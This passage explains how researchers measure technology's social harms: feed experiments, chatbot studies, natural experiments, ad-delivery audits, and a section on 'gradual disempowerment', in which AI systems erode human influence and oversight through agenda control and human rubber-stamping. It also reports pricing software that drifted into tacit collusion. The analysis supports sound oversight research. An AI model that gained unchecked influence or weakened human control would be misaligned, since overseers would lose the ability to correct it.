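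Related experiments had similar results. In one, with about 23,000 Facebook users, researchers removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset for three months. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works, this greatly reduced the political news those users saw but did not change their attitudes. In another, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, researchers removed political advertisements from the feeds of a random subset on each platform for six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

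In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the control version had changed during the feed experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Some of these changes pushed unreliable news down the feed. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argued that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

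The original study found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower on the ranked feed than on the unranked one. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout, the gap without them would have been only about 22%, because 59.1 / 0.76 is roughly 78. This correction is crude, because the two analyses defined untrustworthy content differently and the drop began only on 3 November, nearly six weeks into a three-month experiment. But a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the changes' effect. On these figures, the criticism weakens the finding about misinformation but does not reverse it.

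The finding on attitudes is also harder to interpret because part of the experiment used an unusually cautious version of the algorithm as the comparison. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes 12 of the 63 changes Meta had made, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Meta withdrew some of them on 30 November or in early December, while the experiment was still running. The control version therefore changed at least twice, and the full list of changes is still not public.

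Jackson reports that the researchers stand by the study's process and results, and that they had warned at the time that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers had written in the study that a different ranking system might have given different results. The researchers registered their plans in advance, but platforms have no similar duty to register changes to their algorithms. Nobody can settle the matter by repeating the experiment, either. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, points out that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, so the product in the experiment no longer exists.

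### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook experiments removed an algorithm that people had already used for years. This reveals the algorithm's effects on them only if those effects disappear once it is removed. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay 4,965 Americans to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

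Among the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved political opinions to the right. For example, 25.2% of those assigned to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The ranked group was also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Among the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither switch changed how people identified politically or how much they disliked the other party.

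The accounts that people followed help to explain this. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts, which led some people to follow conservative activists. They kept following those activists after the algorithm was turned off, so the posts kept arriving. An experiment that only removes an algorithm can therefore find no effect even though the algorithm has already changed people's opinions.

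People can disagree about whether a shift in opinion is a harm, but it is an aggregate effect, too small to see in any one person. The evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than the evidence that switching on had an effect. Participants had chosen their original feeds or kept the default, so the two groups may have differed in how easily they were influenced. The group that switched on was also small, and several of its results would each be expected by chance about one time in 40.

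These results make it harder to test a suspected harm. If a product's effects persist after people stop using it, an experiment needs people who have never used it, and for a popular product there may be few left. Exposing them to the product is also harder to justify ethically than taking it away from existing users.

### Changing what a feed promotes

Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's help, using a browser extension that reorders posts as they load. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three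 days. For the next seven days, it moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Reducing hostile content in their feeds made them 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls, and increasing it made them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The changes in anger and sadness appeared in surveys within the feed but not in the survey afterwards.

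The experiment found no significant difference in time spent, reposts or likes. A platform that ran the same test and looked only at its usual engagement measures would probably have concluded that the two feeds were equally good. However, the experiment changed only the participants' feeds. If X demoted hostile posts for all users, politicians and activists might write fewer of them, or find hostile wording that the classifier does not recognise. The total treatment effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured.

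Soon afterwards, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) ran a bigger test, covering 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months during and after the 2024 election. An extension gave each participant one of five alternative rankings or the platform's own. According to the paper's title, the result was less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". Six months is long enough to see whether an effect seen after one week fades, though the participants were still scattered among millions of people with ordinary feeds.

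### Chatbots and loneliness

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that replied in text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to conversations about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything at all, which made nine combinations. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI.

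For a given amount of use, people who used either of the chatbot's voices were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it at the end than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial scores.

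That last result does not come from the randomisation, because participants chose how long to talk. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more. To test whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, perhaps by paying some heavy users to cut down.

The randomised comparisons leave out any harm that the expressive voice did by making people talk longer, because they compare people with equal use. People given that voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Loneliness fell slightly over the month once the researchers accounted for time spent, but they acknowledge that the season could explain the fall, since no group went without a chatbot.

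Other studies have addressed some of these gaps. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do another activity without AI. The study lasted three weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, another companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. But it was not randomised, and only 439 of the 1,182 people who took the first survey returned for the second. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people left. None of these studies combines random assignment, a group without a chatbot and a year of follow-up.

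### Slow changes and changes that reach everyone

Even a year-long experiment may be too short. In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) simulated a growing social network in which a program suggested friends of friends. At first the suggestions made the number of connections per person more equal, but over time they could make it much less equal. The effects lasted after the suggestions stopped, partly because people had met further friends through the suggested ones. Real networks may behave differently, but in this one a short experiment would have found a benefit even where the long-term effect was harmful.

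Some harms would go undetected however long the experiment ran. Suppose universities stop setting essays because so many students use AI to write them. Students in a holdout group without AI then lose the practice of writing essays too. Similarly, if newspapers rewrite their headlines to suit a ranking algorithm, people with a chronological feed also read the new headlines. If widespread use changes everybody's outcome by the same amount, g, then g is part of both μ_T(p) and μ_C(p), so it cancels when the experimenter subtracts one from the other, whereas the total treatment effect includes it in full.

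Larger clusters help only if the change stays inside them. A company could randomise towns to measure the effect of late-night messages, since most friends live near each other. University examinations and newspaper headlines are often the same across a whole country, and they may take years to change. An experiment on them would have to give the technology to some countries at random and withhold it from others, and no company or government has the power to do that.

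## Population statistics and natural experiments

Researchers can't randomly assign an AI system to some countries and not others, but new products usually reach some towns, colleges or industries before others, often for reasons that have little to do with the people there. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*, and they can use it to estimate a product's effect from ordinary statistics on health or prices. If they compare whole communities, the estimate also includes the effects people have on one another, which an A/B test leaves out.

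### Difference-in-differences

The usual method, *difference-in-differences*, takes the change in a group that got the product and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that did not:

effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

T₁ and T₂ are the average outcomes in the treated group before and after the product arrives, and C₁ and C₂ are the averages in the comparison group.

Suppose the messaging app described earlier launches its late-night feature in one city, where average sleep falls from 420 minutes a night to 407. In a second city without the feature, sleep falls from 430 minutes to 427. The estimated effect is (407 − 420) − (427 − 430) = −10 minutes, which is the full loss. The A/B test detected only four minutes of it. A before-and-after comparison of the first city would have given a loss of 13 minutes, because it includes three minutes that the second city lost too, perhaps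 in a hot summer. Comparing the cities only after the launch would have given 20, because people in the first city already slept 10 minutes less.

The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the feature, sleep in the two cities would have changed by the same amount. The cities can start with different amounts of sleep. But if a new factory with night shifts reduced sleep in the first city by five minutes, on top of the three minutes that both cities lost, the true effect of the feature is only five minutes. Researchers can check whether sleep changed by similar amounts in both cities in earlier years. A match supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, since the factory might open in the same month as the feature.

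### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted colleges a few at a time, and students could join only with an email address from an admitted college. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this gradual expansion to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health.

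The researchers collected the dates when Facebook became available at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed the most recently added colleges. The outcomes came from a national survey of student health with more than 430,000 responses between 2000 and 2008. The survey didn't ask about Facebook, so the researchers compared students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that didn't. At colleges with access, about 85% of students had a profile by September 2005.

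With many colleges and 17 rounds of the survey, the method becomes a regression:

outcome = college effect + survey-round effect + β × Facebook + student characteristics + error

The college effect absorbs lasting differences between colleges, and the survey-round effect absorbs changes that affected students everywhere, such as a recession. β is the estimated effect of having Facebook at the college.

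Poor mental health, measured by an index of symptoms and treatment, rose by 0.085 standard deviations, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. At a college of 10,000 students, that would mean 200 depressed students on top of the usual 2,500, and no campus doctor could have identified which 200 they were.

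Colleges that got Facebook early were more selective, and their students had worse mental health to begin with. These differences would bias the result only if they also caused mental health to follow different trends across colleges. The researchers found no sign of that in the semesters before Facebook arrived. Allowing each group of colleges its own linear trend lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.077. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey round, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time because they enrolled in different years. That comparison doesn't require different colleges to follow parallel trends, and it also pointed to harm, which grew with longer exposure.

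Facebook had this effect while working as intended, by showing students their classmates' social lives. The harm was greatest among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with their classmates, such as those who lived off campus and missed social events.

*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, criticizes much of the research on this subject for amounting to a graph with a vertical line marking when some technology arrived. It lists this study as one of the few whose design might support causal conclusions.

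The design stopped working once Facebook had reached nearly every college, at the end of 2005. A college that joined after that could be compared only with colleges that already had Facebook, and this comparison understates an effect that grows over time. Suppose Facebook worsens the index by 0.05 in its first semester and by another 0.05 in its second, and college A gets it one semester before college B. When B gets it, the index worsens by 0.05 at both colleges, so the estimated effect is zero. Newer versions of the method exclude such comparisons. Using these versions, Braghieri and colleagues could estimate the effect for only two periods after Facebook's arrival.

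Any claim about the long run therefore rests on assumptions. The researchers calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among American students between 2000 and 2019 if its use and effects stayed the same and the effects did not accumulate. They acknowledge that their finding about longer exposure casts doubt on the last assumption. The study also can't measure the effects of features that Facebook added later, or benefits such as keeping in touch with distant friends.

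The paper also came late, appearing in 2022, when Facebook's first student users were approaching forty. The study was possible because the survey had asked the same questions since 2000, four years before Facebook launched. The organisers revised the questions so heavily after spring 2008 that later answers are hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time, so that drivers can find cheap fuel. Economists can see every price, but when pricing software became widely available in 2017, there was no public record of which stations used it, and there still isn't. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations used the software from how they behaved. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023),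 explain the method in a shorter article with the same title.

They tracked four measures at each station: how many times a day it changed prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to the cost of crude oil and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week when the station's pattern changed most sharply, which they treated as a break. A single break could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was coming onto the market.

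Stations choose whether to adopt, and a manager who buys new software may be better at the job in other ways. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that influences whether a station adopts but has no other effect on its profits. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted, because a high share suggests that headquarters was helping to pay for the software. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale cost, by about 15%.

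The increase depended on the competition. In markets with just two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted than where none had. Harrington (2024) quotes the paper's conclusion that in these markets margins rise "only if all stations adopt". An earlier version by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) has more detail on pairs of rivals:

| Local market | Change in average margin |
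|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | None detected |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | 38% higher (3.2 cents per litre) |

On a 50-litre tank, 3.2 cents per litre comes to €1.60, which few drivers would notice among the daily swings in fuel prices.

The stations' behaviour suggests how this happened. Where both rivals had adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to follow its increases. Suppose a station sells 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents, earning €80. If it cuts its price by a cent and takes 300 litres from a slow rival, it earns 1,300 × 7 cents = €91. If the rival matches the cut within minutes, the station gains no customers and earns €70. Once both programs respond that fast, neither station gains by cutting its price, and prices stay high without any agreement.

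Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs, which fits the idea that the programs learned not to undercut each other. A trial in the first few months would probably have missed the rise, as would a trial at one station whose rival still set prices by hand.

This is one of the clearest real cases of harm caused by components that each work as intended. Every program was supposed to raise its owner's profit, and drivers paid more only where the programs competed with each other. The conduct may also be legal. Clark and Ershov explain that competition law in most places targets communication between firms, whereas each station could have bought its software independently. They know of no direct evidence that any company behaved anticompetitively.

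The exact figures deserve less confidence than the pattern. The 2020 version used three behavioural measures, which only partly overlap with the four used later. It classified about 30% of stations as adopters and put the average increase in margins at 9%. Both versions found the contrast between markets where some stations had adopted and markets where all had. A brand's headquarters might also have changed its pricing strategy when it bought the software. If so, the instrumented estimate of the software's effect would include the effect of the new strategy. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to carry out a census of pricing software, which would replace the guesswork about adoption and show whether rivals were using the same program.

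### Excess words in scientific papers

When a technology arrives almost everywhere at once, researchers have to use the past as their comparison. Epidemiologists did this during the COVID-19 pandemic by estimating *excess mortality*, the number of deaths above that expected from earlier years. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to words.

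"Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary" used 15.1 million biomedical abstracts to measure the share that contained each word in each year. It extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 to predict each word's share in 2024 if there had been no chatbots. The word "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than predicted, so a language model had probably processed at least 5.2% of them. "Delves" was 28 times as common as predicted. Combining many such words raised the minimum to 13.5%, or at least 200,000 papers a year.

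The kind of word that became more common helps identify the cause. Vocabulary also shifted during the pandemic, but the new words were mostly about content, such as "remdesivir". The excess words of 2024 were nearly all stylistic, and a new disease or research topic would not explain that.

The same group has since improved the estimate. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the fact that a collection of papers is a mixture. If β is the share written with AI, h is the share of human texts that contain a word and m is the share of AI-assisted texts that contain it, then the share of all texts containing it is

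q = (1 − β)h + βm, so β = (q − h)/(m − h)

Nobody knows m, but it can't exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with a predicted 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts were AI-assisted. Counting texts that contain any of a large set of marker words brings the minimum close to the true value, because nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them and m is therefore close to 1. By this method, 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance by the end of 2025.

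Both studies detect AI's influence across many papers, but neither can show whether a particular paper's author used it. They also don't measure harm. The word counts are consistent with the papers being clearer than before, and many authors presumably welcomed the help. In 2025 the estimated share was 72% in countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% in countries where most are. To find a harm, somebody would have to measure an outcome, such as invented citations, and show that AI had made it more common.

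The comparison with the past also gets weaker each year. Holzwarth and colleagues call their extrapolation "more tenuous" as the time since 2022 grows. People may pick up words that chatbots use often without using a chatbot themselves, or avoid those words so that they don't appear to have used one. Present-day papers written without AI make a poor comparison group, because the few authors who still write that way are unlikely to be typical.

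### Early-warning signals of tipping points

All these studies measured a change after it had happened. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for statistical signs that a system is close to a *tipping point*, where a small further push causes a large and perhaps irreversible change, such as a clear lake turning murky or a fishery collapsing.

The idea is that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the formulas. If disturbances fade at a rate r, and random shocks of strength σ keep arriving, then

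autocorrelation = e⁻ʳ and variance = σ²/2r

*Autocorrelation* here is the correlation between one reading and the next. If r is 0.7 and readings are weekly, half of any disturbance remains at the next reading. If r falls to 0.1, 90% remains, so autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The variance becomes seven times as large because each shock is still fading when the next arrives. An observer could see both changes while the average looked normal.

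The signals are much less dependable than this suggests. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that even fairly simple ecological models can collapse without the usual signals. In a cloud-cover system examined in *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023), autocorrelation never rose before the tipping point, and variance rose in only one of the five variables. The signals can also be false alarms. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals and never tip.

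According to *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, financial market prices did not show the slow recovery the theory predicts, but they did become more variable before every known crash in the study. No crash followed seven other strong rises in variability.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports that more than half of the alarms tested at a threshold of one standard deviation were false positives. At two standard deviations, the false-positive rate was about 10%, and the method caught at most 65% of the real cases. Even at those rates, most alarms would be false if few of the monitored systems were heading for collapse, as with the classifier for severe conversations.

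*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) explains that the historical evidence has a bias of its own. Researchers often test the signals on systems they already know collapsed. Some of those systems were never losing stability and collapsed because of an unlucky run of shocks. As such a run carries the system away from its normal state, each reading resembles the last and the readings spread out, so autocorrelation and variance both rise. Researchers then credit the method with a warning, although the rise was just the start of the collapse. The fallacy is to confuse the chance of seeing the signals in a system that collapsed with the chance that a system showing them will collapse.

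Data on societies are also too sparse. The cloud study calculated its signals in moving windows a quarter as long as the record. With twenty years of annual statistics, each window would hold five readings, far too few to estimate a correlation. If a harm grows steadily, without a tipping point, the theory also gives no reason to expect a signal.

### Gradual disempowerment

A harm would be hardest to find in population statistics if it made most of them look better. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could cause people to lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power.

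Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions such as companies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people leverage beyond their votes and purchases. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep humans in charge will tend to lose out to those that don't. The institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and people would have fewer ways to make them do so. Kulveit and colleagues write that this can happen "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

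"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Relative disempowerment could look like success. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share of income paid to workers falls from 60%, roughly the American figure for the past century, to 12%. Workers' total income would still double. Crime might also fall and public services improve. Elections would go on as before, although politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to word them.

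The labour share would at least register a change, but a fall would be ambiguous. It would also fall if ordinary people came to own the machines and live on the profits, which might leave them more powerful than before. Globalisation or a decline in trade unions could lower it too, even without AI.

### Indicators of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several more direct measures. Their economic measures are AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content humans create and how common close relationships with AI are. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They admit that many of these systems have no external reference point, so nobody can say which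 reading would be healthy. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, has begun to collect such indicators.

Most of these figures measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that using AI can empower people. A programmer who has AI write all her code may get far more done and still decide what to build. The post suggests interviewing people about how they use AI, asking whether they can predict what a system will do, and checking whether the people meant to oversee it rubber-stamp its decisions.

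This last check could produce a useful statistic. Suppose that each year a city slips 100 wrong recommendations into the cases its welfare officers review, and corrects them before anyone is affected. If officers catch 80 in the first year and 30 in the third, human control has weakened, even if the officers still sign every decision and the software makes fewer mistakes than ever. A reply to the post points out that the check would mainly cover errors testers think of. It would also miss cases where officers spot a mistake but keep quiet, perhaps because they fear liability.

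The most formal proposal comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that the problem still has no widely accepted metrics. They propose tracking *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

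A committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal winning coalitions, one for each possible group of three members. If AI systems replace two of the members, only one of these coalitions is entirely human, and AI systems outnumber humans in three. Humans still hold most of the seats, but they can now win a vote without an AI's support only if all three agree.

AI can also gain influence without a vote. If software picks the three job applicants that an all-human committee sees, the committee's coalitions are unchanged, but the software has already rejected everyone else. Moon and Boudreaux call this *agenda control*. It is one of their three routes to lost agency, along with removing humans from decisions and giving AI systems a say in them. They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas like democratic government and military decisions. They also want organisations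 to test whether they could put people back in charge, which would require someone who still has the necessary expertise.

That test matters because a low level of influence need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong human influence, and treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost any realistic way to regain influence. According to the paper, such a score depends on value judgements about which kinds of influence count and whose interests are represented. A single number also doesn't show how influence is divided. A country might score well even if a few executives directed all the AI systems and most citizens had no say.

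### Criticism of the thesis

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe treat technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders. Jedlička finds only feedback that makes matters worse in the versions by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas new technologies in the past have provoked conflict that changed how people used them. How people respond to AI will also depend on how they interpret it. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is failing, and fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause upheaval well before AI could take control.

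Kulveit and colleagues discuss one kind of correction, in which one institution restrains another, but they expect it to backfire. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays citizens an income, the citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be or that voters would fail to respond. Jedlička's historical examples don't settle this either, because in all of them the people resisting still had labour to withhold.

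Statisticians could look for evidence of either side's claims. If Jedlička is right, strikes, new laws or refusals to use AI should follow a fall in human influence, and that influence should then partly recover. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such efforts should become less effective as institutions rely less on people. Publishing the indicators could change the outcome, since a convincing forecast of disempowerment might provoke the opposition that prevents it.

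Establishing that AI was the cause would be even harder. Kulveit and colleagues describe a worldwide process driven by competition. A country that stayed out of it would probably be a poor comparison, because it would differ from the others in many ways and still feel the effects through trade. Smaller comparisons are possible while adoption is uneven. If cities bring AI into their welfare offices in different years, researchers could use difference-in-differences to see whether citizens' appeals become less likely to succeed, or whether officers catch fewer planted errors. They would need measurements from before the first city adopted AI, and they would lose the comparison group once every city had adopted it, as happened when Facebook reached all the colleges.

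## Outside audits and measurements across organisations

Population statistics can take years to reveal a harm, as they did with Facebook and students' mental health. Outsiders can sometimes find one within days by using a system as an ordinary customer would and recording the results. This is called an *outside audit*, and it needs no help from the company that runs the system. But most audits cover a single company, and some harms show up only when somebody compares results from several.

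### Buying adverts to see who receives them

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Facebook's software then decides which members of that audience see the advert. Journalists had already shown that advertisers could abuse the first step, for instance by excluding some ethnic groups from housing adverts. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested the second step in *Discrimination through optimization*. They chose neutral audiences, spent over $8,500 on hundreds of adverts and measured who saw them.

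Facebook told advertisers the sex and location of the people who saw an advert, but not their race. The researchers inferred race from location, using North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They built an audience of 400,000 white voters around Raleigh and Wilmington and 400,000 Black voters around Charlotte, Greensboro and other cities. If Facebook then reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the advert, that person was probably white. A second audience swapped the areas so the researchers could check that they were not mistaking a difference between cities for one between races.

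In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi company jobs an audience that was 75% Black. The researchers had asked for the same audience each time. Some of their housing adverts reached an audience that was over 72% Black, and others one that was about 51% Black.

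These gaps come from an auction, which Facebook holds each time it has space to show someone an advert. The advert with the highest score wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer's bid to advertise a lumber job comes to $5 per click, and the software predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the advert scores 10 cents for a man and 5 cents for a woman. If the best rival advert scores 8 cents, all of the men and none of the women see the lumber advert.

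The software made such predictions before anyone had reacted to the advert. In one test, Ali and colleagues used images that were over 98% transparent, so people saw a blank white square but a program could read the picture. The hidden image still affected who received the adverts.

The daily budget also affected who saw an advert. The audience was over 55% men with a very small budget and under 45% men with a large one. A likely reason is that other advertisers compete harder for women, so adverts with small budgets lose those auctions. Dwork and Ilvento had proved a year earlier that competition between fair advertisers could have this kind of effect.

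The researchers tested only their own adverts, so the figures don't show how skewed job and housing adverts are on average. But the audit found a harm that no complaint would have revealed. The advertisers had excluded nobody, the auction had chosen the adverts with the highest scores, and a woman who never saw the advert for the lumber job couldn't know she had missed it.

### The 2022 settlement and its metric

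In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over its housing adverts and announced a settlement the same day. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in ad delivery. It denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022).

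Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. For each housing advert, it compares two sets of shares. A group's *eligible share* is its share of all the adverts, from any advertiser, that people in the chosen audience saw on Meta over the past 30 days. Its *delivered share* is its share of the times that Meta showed this particular advert, which advertisers call *impressions*. Then

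variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

where the sum runs over the groups. (This is not the variance of ordinary statistics.) If the eligible shares are 50% men and 50% women, and the advert goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to make the shares match.

While an advert runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and adjusts the advertiser's bids to reduce it. Users state their own sex, but Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

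The settlement does not require a low variance for every advert. It sets a minimum *coverage*, the percentage of housing adverts whose variance must be below a threshold. Meta chose the consulting firm Guidehouse to check the figures, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024, for adverts with at least 300 impressions:

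| Variance | Coverage required | Coverage achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met the slightly stricter targets for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions. But the targets allow about a fifth of housing adverts to exceed 10% for race, with no limit on how far they can exceed it.

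### What the reviewer could not check

Guidehouse recalculated the coverage and got exactly the same figures as Meta. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but it is much weaker evidence that the underlying numbers were right, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advert. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it tested the method's sensitivity on invented user data. The test results depended on how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a race, and Guidehouse considered Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable.

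Imana and colleagues point out that Meta pays the reviewer, and that the reviewer runs no test adverts and receives no information about cost. They also found three gaps in the settlement.

First, the metric counts impressions rather than people. If Meta showed an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women would each receive half the impressions. The variance would be zero if they also made up equal shares of the eligible audience.

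Coverage also counts every advert equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. The researchers illustrated this with nearly 33,000 political adverts, since Meta publishes data on those. If Meta exempted the largest 19% of them, it would exempt 79% of their impressions. Nobody has shown that Meta does this, but the settlement would permit it.

Finally, Meta can meet the targets by *levelling down*, which means showing the advert to fewer people in the group that was seeing it more, without showing it to more people in the other group.

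Imana and colleagues tested the system in practice by running 36 pairs of identical adverts, with the system on for one advert in each pair and off for the other. Leaving a real housing advert unlabelled would have broken Meta's rules, so they used adverts for other things, such as golf, hair products and universities, and switched the system on by labelling one advert in each pair as housing.

The system reduced variance. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But on average the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. For the hair product, which Meta's software would otherwise have shown mainly to Black women, both groups in the comparison saw less of the advert in four of six tests.

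This is a mild case of the problem with incomplete scores. The settlement specified variance, and the loss took the form of lower reach and higher cost, which nobody had to report. The loss was avoidable, because when the researchers split an advert's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

Their evidence on variance is weakened because they could not see the eligible shares and had to estimate them from the average delivery of the adverts that ran with the system on. Those adverts were therefore bound to look fairly close to the target. The figures for reach and cost don't depend on that estimate, although they come from adverts run in one state with a budget of $20 each.

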